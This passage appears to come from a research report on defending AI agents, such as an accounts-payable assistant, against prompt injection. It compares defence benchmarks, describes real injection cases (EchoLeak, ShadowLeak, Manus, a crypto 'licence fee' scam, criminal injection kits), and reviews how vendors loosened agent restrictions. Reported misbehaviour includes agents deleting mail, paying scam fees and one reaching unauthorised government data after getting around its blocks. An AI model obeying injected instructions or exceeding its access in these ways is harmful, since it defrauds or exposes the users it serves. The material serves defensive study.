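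Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent could still complete under a similar rule. One of their comparison agents kept all text in the model's context and lost its consequential tools once that context contained untrusted data. The figures are the percentages of tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed when it was not under attack.

| AgentDojo tasks | No checks | Consequential tools blocked after untrusted text | FIDES with policies |
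|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many travel tasks used tools that the policies allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the simple agent's performance didn't drop there, while FIDES did worse because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. In banking and Slack, the rule severely reduced performance. This supports David C's view that the rule would massively limit what agents can do.

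With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES recovered part of the loss, completing 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. A better model should not fix these failures, since any system that completed the tasks would also follow instructions in an attacker's file.

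### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs. In all six, once the model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table applies the designs to the payables assistant.

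| Pattern | How it works | What an invoice's text cannot do | What it still can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reach the model | Nothing, but the assistant cannot read invoices |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Add a tool call | Change what goes into a call, such as the amount |
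| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Affect other invoices | Misreport its own contents |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by reference | Reach the model that uses tools | Supply false values |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program first | Change the program | Supply false values |
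| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | No limit, since the pattern guards against text in the request | Anything the other defences allow |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick its model into answering yes, but an attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice. A good standard for judging the remaining attacks is whether they achieve anything that sending ordinary documents would not.

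The guarantees depend on the software enforcing the separation, for instance by accepting only a number where the agent expects a number. CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", so its losses show how much usefulness that pattern gives up. For the plain dual LLM pattern, Narisetty and colleagues list a design but no measured loss. The loss from an action selector is obvious without a test, because a payables assistant that cannot read invoices is useless.

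### Rules for each tool call

Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues published in 2025, checks an agent's tool calls against rules. A rule might allow `payments.send` only for amounts up to €500 and accounts on a given list. Usually, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and ordinary code enforces them. Narisetty and colleagues note that a company can install Progent between an existing agent and its tools without altering the agent, which is much less work than rebuilding the assistant around CaMeL.

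Progent guarantees that a tool call outside the current rules does not run. It does not track where an argument came from, so if a rule allows payments to any account, it allows payments to the attacker's. By default, a model also revises the rules as tool results arrive, so untrusted text can influence them. If staff write the rules by hand and no model can widen them, the guarantee no longer depends on any model, but the company has to foresee every legitimate payment.

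Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the revisions. They ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated everything three times. The percentages are the shares of task-and-attack pairs in which the attacker succeeded.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
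| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but its average attack success rates are low partly because they include the office tasks, where no attacks succeeded because the small model ignored them even without a defence. Leaving those tasks out raises the two Progent averages to about 6.4% and 4.0%. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded in roughly eight of 216 runs, compared with four for the standard attack, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

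The adaptive attack was also a single hand-written template. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that aiming it at the model that revises the rules made it less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They say the test does not establish that such defences resist a determined attacker.

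Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and to 25.8% under the adaptive attack. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In banking, however, completion hardly changed, from 31.9% without a defence to 31.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

### A broader adaptive test

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo because benchmarks with fixed attacks had made weak defences look strong, as the adaptive attacks on twelve published defences had already shown. AutoDojo uses a language model to revise an attack over six rounds, based only on how often each version worked. They ran it against ten defences. The results below are for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. Attack rates are again shares of task-and-attack pairs.

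| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a plan, partly using a model | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
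| Progent | Checks calls against rules | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program and checks the source of arguments | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ma and colleagues single out five defences that had kept the fixed attack's success rate low on this model. Adapting the attack raised its success rate against all of them except Progent. The filters did worst. DRIFT, which asks a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, did better than the filters but worse than Progent. CaMeL and ROPE also held. Both check where an argument came from, which rewording an attack does not change.

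Progent held under the adapted attack, but that does not make it safe. Its attack success rate on the banking tasks was 10.4%. If the payables assistant received 200 injected invoices a year, that rate would mean about 21 successful frauds. Adaptation also raised Progent's overall attack success rate slightly on three of the other four models, for example from 1.5% to 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues regard the measured rates as a lower bound because they tuned their attacks against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test.

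In AutoDojo's banking tests, which are the most relevant to a payments permission, CaMeL let through no attacks on any of the five models. ROPE let through none on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and completed at most two fewer of the 16 banking tasks than the undefended agent. Checking the source of one argument, the account number, may therefore give payments most of the protection that CaMeL does, with a much smaller loss of completed tasks. Independent researchers need to confirm this, because four people worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE.

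Results were much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and everyday errands. With Progent, agents completed 6.7% of tasks on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, down from 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies for each environment. They cite another team's test, in which agents using CaMeL completed no tasks and let through no attacks. An attack success rate of 0% is meaningless if the agent does nothing, so a company should always consider it together with the task completion rate.

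### Checking an approval record

A precise policy is easier to write when the company already keeps a trustworthy record of what it has approved. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that help run computer networks. The agents read tickets, alerts and logs, some of which contained injected instructions or false claims that a manager had approved a change. A policy gate, written in ordinary code, compared each proposed configuration change with the company's real approval record. The tool, device, patch and change number all had to match, and the maintenance window had to be open.

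Three small open models faced 80 attack scenarios each. Without a defence, they took an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 cases. Warnings in the prompt reduced this to between 18% and 26%. Using a second call to the same model to judge each proposed action, without showing it the ticket or log, reduced it to 10%. With the gate, the agents took no unsafe actions and still did something useful in 99.2% of the attack cases.

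Banning the configuration tool outright left 12 unsafe actions, all of them requests for sensitive information through a tool the ban did not cover. The ban also blocked all 30 legitimate changes in a separate set of cases, while the gate allowed all 30. The company with the payables assistant faces the same choice. Removing the payment tool would stop legitimate payments and would not protect the supplier list.

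Shayoni and colleagues give a 95% upper bound of 1.58% on the gate's unsafe-action rate, but the bound is less informative than it looks. By design, none of the attacks came with a valid approval record, so the gate only had to work as written to block them. In a better test of the gate, which used no language models, they gave it ten valid approvals and 90 faulty ones, with errors such as the wrong device or an expired window. It decided all 100 correctly.

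The results depend on attackers being unable to alter the approval record. The scenarios were synthetic, and each ended after a single action, so the benchmark did not test whether text injected at an early step could cause harm several steps later. For payments, the equivalent record would contain the supplier, confirmed account, order and approved amount. Many companies already have such a record, but its reliability depends on the process for changing it.

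### What remains exposed

An attacker can still put false information into fields that the system is supposed to read, such as a wrong amount or another supplier's order number, or hide text that makes the summary misleading. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Some of the attacks they discounted as harmless changed only the text of a reply. That is reasonable if the concern is payments, but a clerk who decides what to check from the assistant's summary could lose money as a result. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm.

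Policies can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label a new email field could open a gap without causing any visible error. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, a user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one amount was large, without reading the untrusted description. This broke no policy because the labels treated amounts as trusted, even though anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount.

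When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the usual remedy is to ask a person. CaMeL does this, so although it was designed to avoid relying on judgement, it still depends on a clerk who may be busy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and suggest that tracing where data came from could make approvals more effective. A prompt showing that "the account number in this payment comes from the PDF and differs from the one on file" gives a clerk a reason to stop, unlike the day's thirtieth "Approve payment of €1,840?" A company that relies on approvals should therefore measure how often clerks catch planted errors, which none of these studies did.

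The hardest tasks are those whose steps depend on untrusted text. For example, a supplier might write that half the goods arrived broken, that it will take them back, and that the company should pay the rest after the replacement arrives. A program written before reading that email could not contain the right steps. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as dependent on data in this way. A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model helps if the possible steps are known in advance, but not if they have to come from the email.

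Ma and colleagues found that agents are also easier to attack when the user's request is vague. With no defence and a fixed attack, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's goal in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the user left details such as the payee to a document, and 87.5% when the document decided what to do, though the last group had only 24 cases. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept all three rates at or below 11%, but on many of the vaguest requests Progent and DRIFT did so by restricting the agent to reading. A request such as "Pay the morning's invoices" leaves the payee and amount to a document. A company could reduce that exposure by having the request refer to orders that staff have already entered.

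### One permission in one system

The same model can be safe or unsafe depending on the software around it. GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker's fixed instructions in more than half of AutoDojo's cases without a defence and in none with CaMeL. The result with CaMeL doesn't justify trusting GPT-4o-mini itself with payments, but the poor result without a defence isn't enough on its own to forbid using the model behind CaMeL. A condition for lifting a restriction based on architecture should therefore name both the permission and the system. This evidence doesn't support a condition as broad as "Models of this generation may send payments".

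For the payables assistant, a condition might allow payments without approval only to accounts on the confirmed list and only for amounts that match an open order. An independent engineer would read the code that enforces this and send it forbidden payments directly, bypassing the model, as Shayoni and colleagues did with their gate. The company would show who can change the list and the orders, and that none of the assistant's tools can. Testers would then attack the whole product adaptively, mainly to find false assumptions, for example because a forgotten integration can write to the supplier database. The company would also cap payments, because a dishonest supplier could still use the assistant to get paid for goods that never arrived.

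This evidence would stay valid longer than an attack success rate. The payment software still rejects accounts that are not on the list if a stronger attacker appears or the vendor replaces the model. The company would have to review the decision when someone adds a tool, edits a policy or changes how staff confirm accounts, but it can track these internal changes much more easily than attackers' progress. A new model could still affect the assistant's usefulness, such as how many invoices it processes correctly, but ordinary testing can measure that.

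The same evidence would not justify letting the assistant edit supplier records. No label or policy can establish whether an email announcing a new account number came from the supplier, so the company would still have to call the supplier to check.

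## Incidents and attacks observed in deployed systems

Tests and code reviews help a company predict what attackers could do to its accounts-payable assistant, while incident records show what attackers have already done to similar products. A single confirmed theft would prove that the attack works outside a laboratory and show which permission made it possible. A year without thefts proves much less, because the assistant may have resisted many attacks or may never have been attacked.

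To interpret a record, the company needs to know who carried out each attack and how many attacks there were in total. Researchers carried out many of the published attacks, and hardly anyone counts failed attacks.

### Flaws that researchers found first

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Such demonstrations prove that a product was vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited it.

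EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attacker sent an email, and Copilot followed the instructions in it when it retrieved the text. Copilot then collected other data and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe, without the victim clicking on anything. The attack abused two permissions, one to read internal material and one to send requests outside the organisation. The title of the paper *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first "real-world" attack of its kind, but the phrase refers to the product. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers.

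Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in the same product in July 2024. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers reported that February that an email could make Copilot search a user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. EchoLeak achieved much the same result without the click, so the earlier fix had not blocked every way to get data out of the inbox.

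ShadowLeak, also from 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the visit might not appear in the victim's browser history or the employer's security logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no evidence of a public campaign against victims, but victims would have had difficulty noticing one.

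A newer case involved Manus, an AI agent that can read Gmail and run code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised an ordinary hidden instruction and warned the user. Researchers at Salt Labs then emailed a harmless program written in JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. Manus decoded the text and ran the program on its server before warning the user. The flaw has since been patched.

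In all three cases, a stranger could attack the system just by sending an email. These cases are good evidence for keeping restrictions on agents that read outside mail and can also contact outsiders or run code. They are weaker evidence for restricting payments, since none of the attacks involved a payment tool.

### Criminals who target agents

Criminals have also built websites to defraud agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the "license fee" scam, in which four of 26 models paid during a test. The website was disguised as documentation for a Python library and used keywords to rank high in search results. Hidden text and metadata told visiting agents that a $3 licence would resolve an error. The page also included code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and displayed a fake access key after payment. Ten GitHub repositories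 linked to similar sites.

The scam targeted agents with permission to pay, but Zscaler did not confirm any payments by agents outside its test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, so Zscaler thought the money might have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a $3 payment would not prove that the scam had fooled an agent. In Zscaler's test, the agent had no spending limits and no real money. The scam did not rely on a single flaw that a vendor could fix, but security companies can block the sites, and an agent's owner can cap its payments or require approval.

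The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, records financial losses from the two campaigns Zscaler reported and describes the harm as "realized, not just potential". The register labels the text as AI-generated, and Zscaler had not established that any fraud took place. Counting entries in such registers can therefore overstate harm as well as miss it.

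None of the four cases above has a confirmed victim, so we can't tell from them how often people lose money to injected agents. Some people may still have lost money this way.

Criminals are now selling tools for indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on them in August, drawing on research that the security company Proofpoint published in July. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injected instructions.

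One of the PDFs looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contained an instruction for any agent reading it to send all spreadsheets to an email address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with it. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the instruction where the tool had placed it. The calendar invitations may be more effective, because some calendars add them automatically and an assistant may then summarise them without the user opening anything.

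An advertisement shows that the seller expects customers, but not that the tool works. Proofpoint had seen little use of these techniques and suggested that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Its admission that attacks are still rare is more credible because it sells email security and so has a commercial interest in the threat.

### Injections on the public web

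Researchers can search web pages for injected instructions without waiting for victims to report attacks. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", had its Gemini model judge whether each instruction was out of place, and had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

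Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or ways to keep AI systems off a site. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying numbers, so the absolute increase may have been small.

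In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, while users' comments and forum posts accounted for 1.8%. In a dataset that also included two other sources, the most common template told AI systems to ignore their instructions and return random numbers.

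Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models that read the page as plain text followed the injections most often, in at most 8% of trials. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter one of these injections about every three and a half years, so it would probably get through its first year without an incident even if it obeyed every injection. But real agents don't read random pages, and the searches would have missed attacks that used none of the known phrases. Common Crawl also doesn't include private email, which is how an attacker would reach the accounts-payable assistant.

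### Pages that a browser agent read

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, comes closer to what agents encounter in use. It uses pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages as possible injections, and the researchers added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched suspicious phrases. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages.

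Three language models then judged each page twice. The researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes found an "operative" injection, meaning an instruction that tried to redirect the agent from its task. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the pages that had already looked suspicious. The count includes attempts whether or not the agent obeyed them. The share of all the pages the agent read would be much lower, but it can't be calculated because the total is missing.

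The researchers rewrote private details on each page, left the injection unchanged, and discarded pages that failed quality checks. The collection has 32,187 pages from the deployed agent and 6,488 from an earlier benchmark. Of the injections, 43% tried to get the agent to take an unauthorised action and 18% tried to extract data, a more threatening mix than Google found. This may be partly because a user's agent reads shared documents and mailboxes as well as public pages. The collection is sorted by goal, not by who wrote the injection, so some may also have come from security researchers or curious users testing the agent. Only 651 of the pages from the deployed agent were emails and 69 were checkout pages, so the collection has few of the pages most like those in the payables assistant's work.

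The researchers then chose 1,024 tasks and rebuilt the pages in a sandbox with invented files, messages and private data. Before each test, they set the attacker's goal, which was either to change the agent's answer or to change the state of an application, for example by altering a file. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, one model analyzed the failure and another changed the injection's wording, format or position, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attacker succeeded.

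| Model | Original injection, all tasks | Changed answer, up to 64 attempts | Changed state, up to 64 attempts | All tasks, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 40.57 | 7.90 | 30.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 81.43 | 28.52 | 65.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 86.00 | 59.45 | 78.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 96.86 | 83.51 | 92.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 98.00 | 82.13 | 93.55 |
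| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 96.86 | 90.03 | 95.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 97.00 | 91.41 | 95.41 |

Every model resisted nearly all the original injections, but the models differed enormously once the injections were revised. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest attack success rates on the original injections but the highest after revision. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 about four times as often as against GPT-5.5, but Sonnet 5 was much harder to break with persistent attacks. A company that chooses a model by its record against today's injections could therefore choose one that is more vulnerable to revised attacks.

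The rates for changing application state matter more for the payables assistant, because changing a supplier's account number is an attack of this kind. Sonnet 5's rate of 7.90% is much lower than its overall rate, and GPT-5.5's 28.52% is less than half its overall rate. Attacks on the other five models succeeded in most cases. Even 7.90% would be too high for an assistant that could send large payments without other protection. But the study tested agents in a sandbox, without the approvals or confirmed account list that a finance product might have.

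The researchers trained a detector on the collection, but adding it helped only moderately. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. Against revised attacks on an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it reduced the attacker's success rate after 64 attempts from 93.55% to 84.18%, and the rate for changes of state from 82.13% to 66.67%. It also blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

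False alarms also matter to anyone trying to learn from logs. If the payables assistant used the same detector, with the same false alarm rate on invoices, it would log nearly 700 false alarms for every 10,000 clean documents. The company could easily conclude that its assistant had resisted hundreds of attacks when there had been none.

The measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model one of the attacked pages and told it to finish the user's task without asking for confirmation. A judge model counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, even if the attacker's goal was only partly met. On 19.74% of pages, Sonnet 5 followed an injection that it had identified as an attack in another test. The original injections had fully achieved their goals in only 2.05% of the sandbox tasks. The corresponding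 figures for newer models were 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra, measured with the judge model. The researchers did not run the 64-attempt attack on either.

### How much clean use a claim needs

Engineers in other fields have worked out how much trouble-free use is enough to support a claim of safety. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) does this for self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

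By the same arithmetic, a small company could need decades to show that its assistant does no worse than its clerks. Suppose the clerks pay one fraudulent invoice in every 50,000 (an invented figure). The assistant would have to pay 150,000 invoices without a fraud, which would take 72 years at forty invoices a week. A vendor that pooled the records of 1,000 such firms could finish in less than four weeks.

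Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached an equally sobering result for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an analyst starts with no idea of how often a program fails, and it then runs for a time t without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is:

t / (t + s)

After six months without a failure, the assistant has a 50% chance of getting through the next six months without one and a one-in-three chance of getting through the next year. It would need 99 years without a failure to have a 99% chance of getting through one more. An analyst with good reasons to expect few failures, such as a code review of the payment software, can start from a more favourable assumption and needs a shorter record, but most of the confidence then comes from the review rather than the record.

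Both calculations assume that future use will resemble past use. This is roughly true of roads but not of prompt injection, because attackers design inputs to make a particular system fail. The vendor's 150,000 invoices might include no attacks, so the company would have to count the attacks the assistant faced instead of the invoices it processed.

Even a count of attacks may mislead if the attackers were not trying very hard. At the rate in the table, an agent running Kimi K2 would have a 55% chance of resisting 100 of the original injections in a row (0.9941^100). An attacker who could revise the injection up to 64 times would still succeed against it in 95.41% of tasks.

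The record also covers only a particular version of the product. The twelve and a half years of test driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be impractical for cars, and a test that long would be even less practical for an assistant, because the vendor might replace its model several times in the first two years.

### Why the record stays short

Victims may not notice an attack, because the agent can still finish the task they gave it. It did so in 182 of the 194 cases where *BrowseSafe++* attackers changed an application's state despite the detector. Someone who asked the assistant to pay invoices would see them paid and have little reason to look for an altered supplier record. They might learn of the change only weeks later, when the supplier complained about a missing payment.

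Unauthorised access without an outside attacker can also go unnoticed for a long time. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) quotes Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the AI and quantum technology firm SandboxAQ on an AI agent that got around its blocks and reached Australian government data it was not authorised to access. He said months passed before anyone noticed. This was not prompt injection, because no attacker had planted an instruction. But if nobody was checking what the agent did, an injected agent could have gone unnoticed just as easily.

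Companies that notice an attack may keep quiet. A firm that lost €50,000 through its assistant might tell its bank and insurer, but a public announcement would embarrass it and could attract other criminals. Vendors learn about some attacks through their own systems, but they have a commercial reason to describe them cautiously. Microsoft's report of no known exploitation is useful because Microsoft runs Copilot and could look for attacks, but it covers only those that left traces Microsoft knew how to find.

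Criminals also choose when to attack. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that injected agents used to be unreliable at carrying out malicious actions. If few companies let assistants make payments, a criminal has little reason to develop an attack on them, and one who has a good attack may save it for a valuable target. A period with few attacks could therefore end quickly once many companies allowed payments. Payment fraud may be rare partly because fewer agents can make payments than can access email. TechRadar cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to email, but only 20% to financial accounts.

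Restrictions make this problem worse. If every company followed the six agencies' advice and kept its assistants away from payments, nobody would lose money through an assistant's payment tool, whether or not the restriction was necessary. In Kaur's calculation, an empty record is equally likely in both cases, so it does not change the odds that the permission is safe. If an agency then required a record of safe payments before easing its advice, no company that followed the advice could produce one.

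The company can partly avoid this problem by recording what the assistant would have paid. For a year, the assistant would draft every payment, while clerks paid from the original orders without using its drafts. Someone would then compare the two lists and read every invoice that led to a difference. If the comparison found twelve injected invoices and two altered drafts, the company would know something about how often it is attacked and how well the assistant resists, without having lost any money. Staged release can then add evidence from small real payments.

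A year in which reviewers found no injected invoices would be much harder to interpret. Attackers might have ignored the company, or they might have sent instructions that the assistant disregarded and reviewers missed because its drafts matched the clerks' payments. The company would therefore have to search the matching invoices too, for hidden text and for instructions addressed to a machine. It could plant some instructions itself to test the search. If reviewers found only six of ten planted instructions, the company should assume that they also missed some real ones.

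## How restrictions have been loosened in practice and how long they last

Several organisations have loosened restrictions on language models without waiting for an agency to define a test. Their decisions show what evidence they accepted as sufficient, and sometimes whether they regretted it. The best-documented examples are a browser extension that its developer released in stages, warning labels on OpenAI's products, and workplace bans at Samsung and the US House of Representatives.

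### A browser extension released in stages

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude models read web pages, click links and fill in forms in accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic launched it in August 2025 for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes tests with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate was 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them, though Anthropic did not say whether it was counting attempts or cases. In one successful attack on the unprotected version, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

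Anthropic also restricted what the extension could do. It had to ask before making a purchase, publishing or sharing personal data, and it could not open sites in some high-risk categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Before making the extension more widely available, Anthropic wanted to test more kinds of attack and get the attack success rates "much closer to zero". This is a loose exit condition, but progress towards it can at least be measured.

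Willison, the programmer behind the rule about reducing a model's privileges, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic had measured that rate in an autonomous mode that it did not recommend, and by default users had to approve more of Claude's actions. The table shows how access widened over the next year, with dates up to December 2025 taken from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.

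| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate in the announcement, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers, then the rest of the waitlist | None |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Opus 4.5, 1.9% with Sonnet 4.5, 2.4% with Haiku 4.5 |
| December 2025 | All paid plans | None |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, now with automatic approval of actions | 0% with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.3% with Fable 5 |

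The November step has the clearest link between a measured rate and a decision. Anthropic wrote that improvements in robustness had "informed" the expansion, and it ran the same automated attacker against the old and new safeguards. Of the attempts that reached Opus 4.5, 7.6% succeeded with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. But the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic counted between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each result. The 1.4% rate therefore means at least 30 successes in a test of probably a few dozen environments, and Anthropic did not say how many of those environments the attacker succeeded in.

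Anthropic reported no new attack success rate when it loosened restrictions in September and December. In September, three weeks after the launch, it increased the number of users tenfold, and its notes for that day list only new features. It may have considered this part of the pilot, since it had promised to expand gradually as it built confidence. In December it cited "months of real-world testing" but did not say what the testing had found.

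In August 2026, Anthropic loosened a different restriction, so that by default Claude no longer waits for the user to approve each action. Instead, a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that do not match. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Anthropic retired its original test because no attack succeeded against three of its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Professional red-teamers supplied stronger attacks for a new test.

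@IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？*, a Japanese trade article, reports that no attack on the old test succeeded against Opus 4.5 running with probes, which scan web content for injections. On the new test, which used better attackers, attacks on the same combination succeeded 16.7% of the time. This combination had the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, when Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome to all Max subscribers.

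The results that supported automatic approval may have a similar weakness. According to @IT, the red-teamers wrote the attacks for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic ran each of 129 scenarios ten times per configuration. The attacks were therefore not designed to break Opus 5 and its new classifier. Anthropic does not claim that the red-teamers revised them against the finished product. Unless they did, the 0% is closer to a static result than an adaptive one. Anthropic checked the few successes against Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

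By November 2026, financial sites were no longer off limits, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* listed them as sites that Claude asks permission to open. Adult and piracy sites are still off limits. The guide gives no date or reason for the change, and no attack success rate on financial sites. It still prohibits Claude from trading stocks or entering sensitive data, and it strongly advises users not to let Claude manage financial accounts. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude still asks before making a purchase.

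A company could therefore use the extension for part of the accounts-payable assistant's job. Anthropic gives the example of collecting amounts and dates from invoices on several vendor portals. But in its safety guide, Anthropic advises against using Claude on work accounts with sensitive company data, so the company would have to decide whether its invoices are sensitive. Anthropic also states there that users are responsible if Claude misuses its access, including for purchases and financial transactions.

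Anthropic has not reported restricting the extension again after any of these steps. It is unclear whether Anthropic considers the product finished. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* noted that the help centre still called it a beta the day after the general release, and the safety guide still did in November.

### OpenAI's labels and Lockdown Mode

In June 2025, OpenAI loosened a restriction on Codex, its coding agent, by letting each user decide whether to give it internet access. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* quotes the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that access was off by default and that people should read about the risks. The documentation listed prompt injection as one of those risks.

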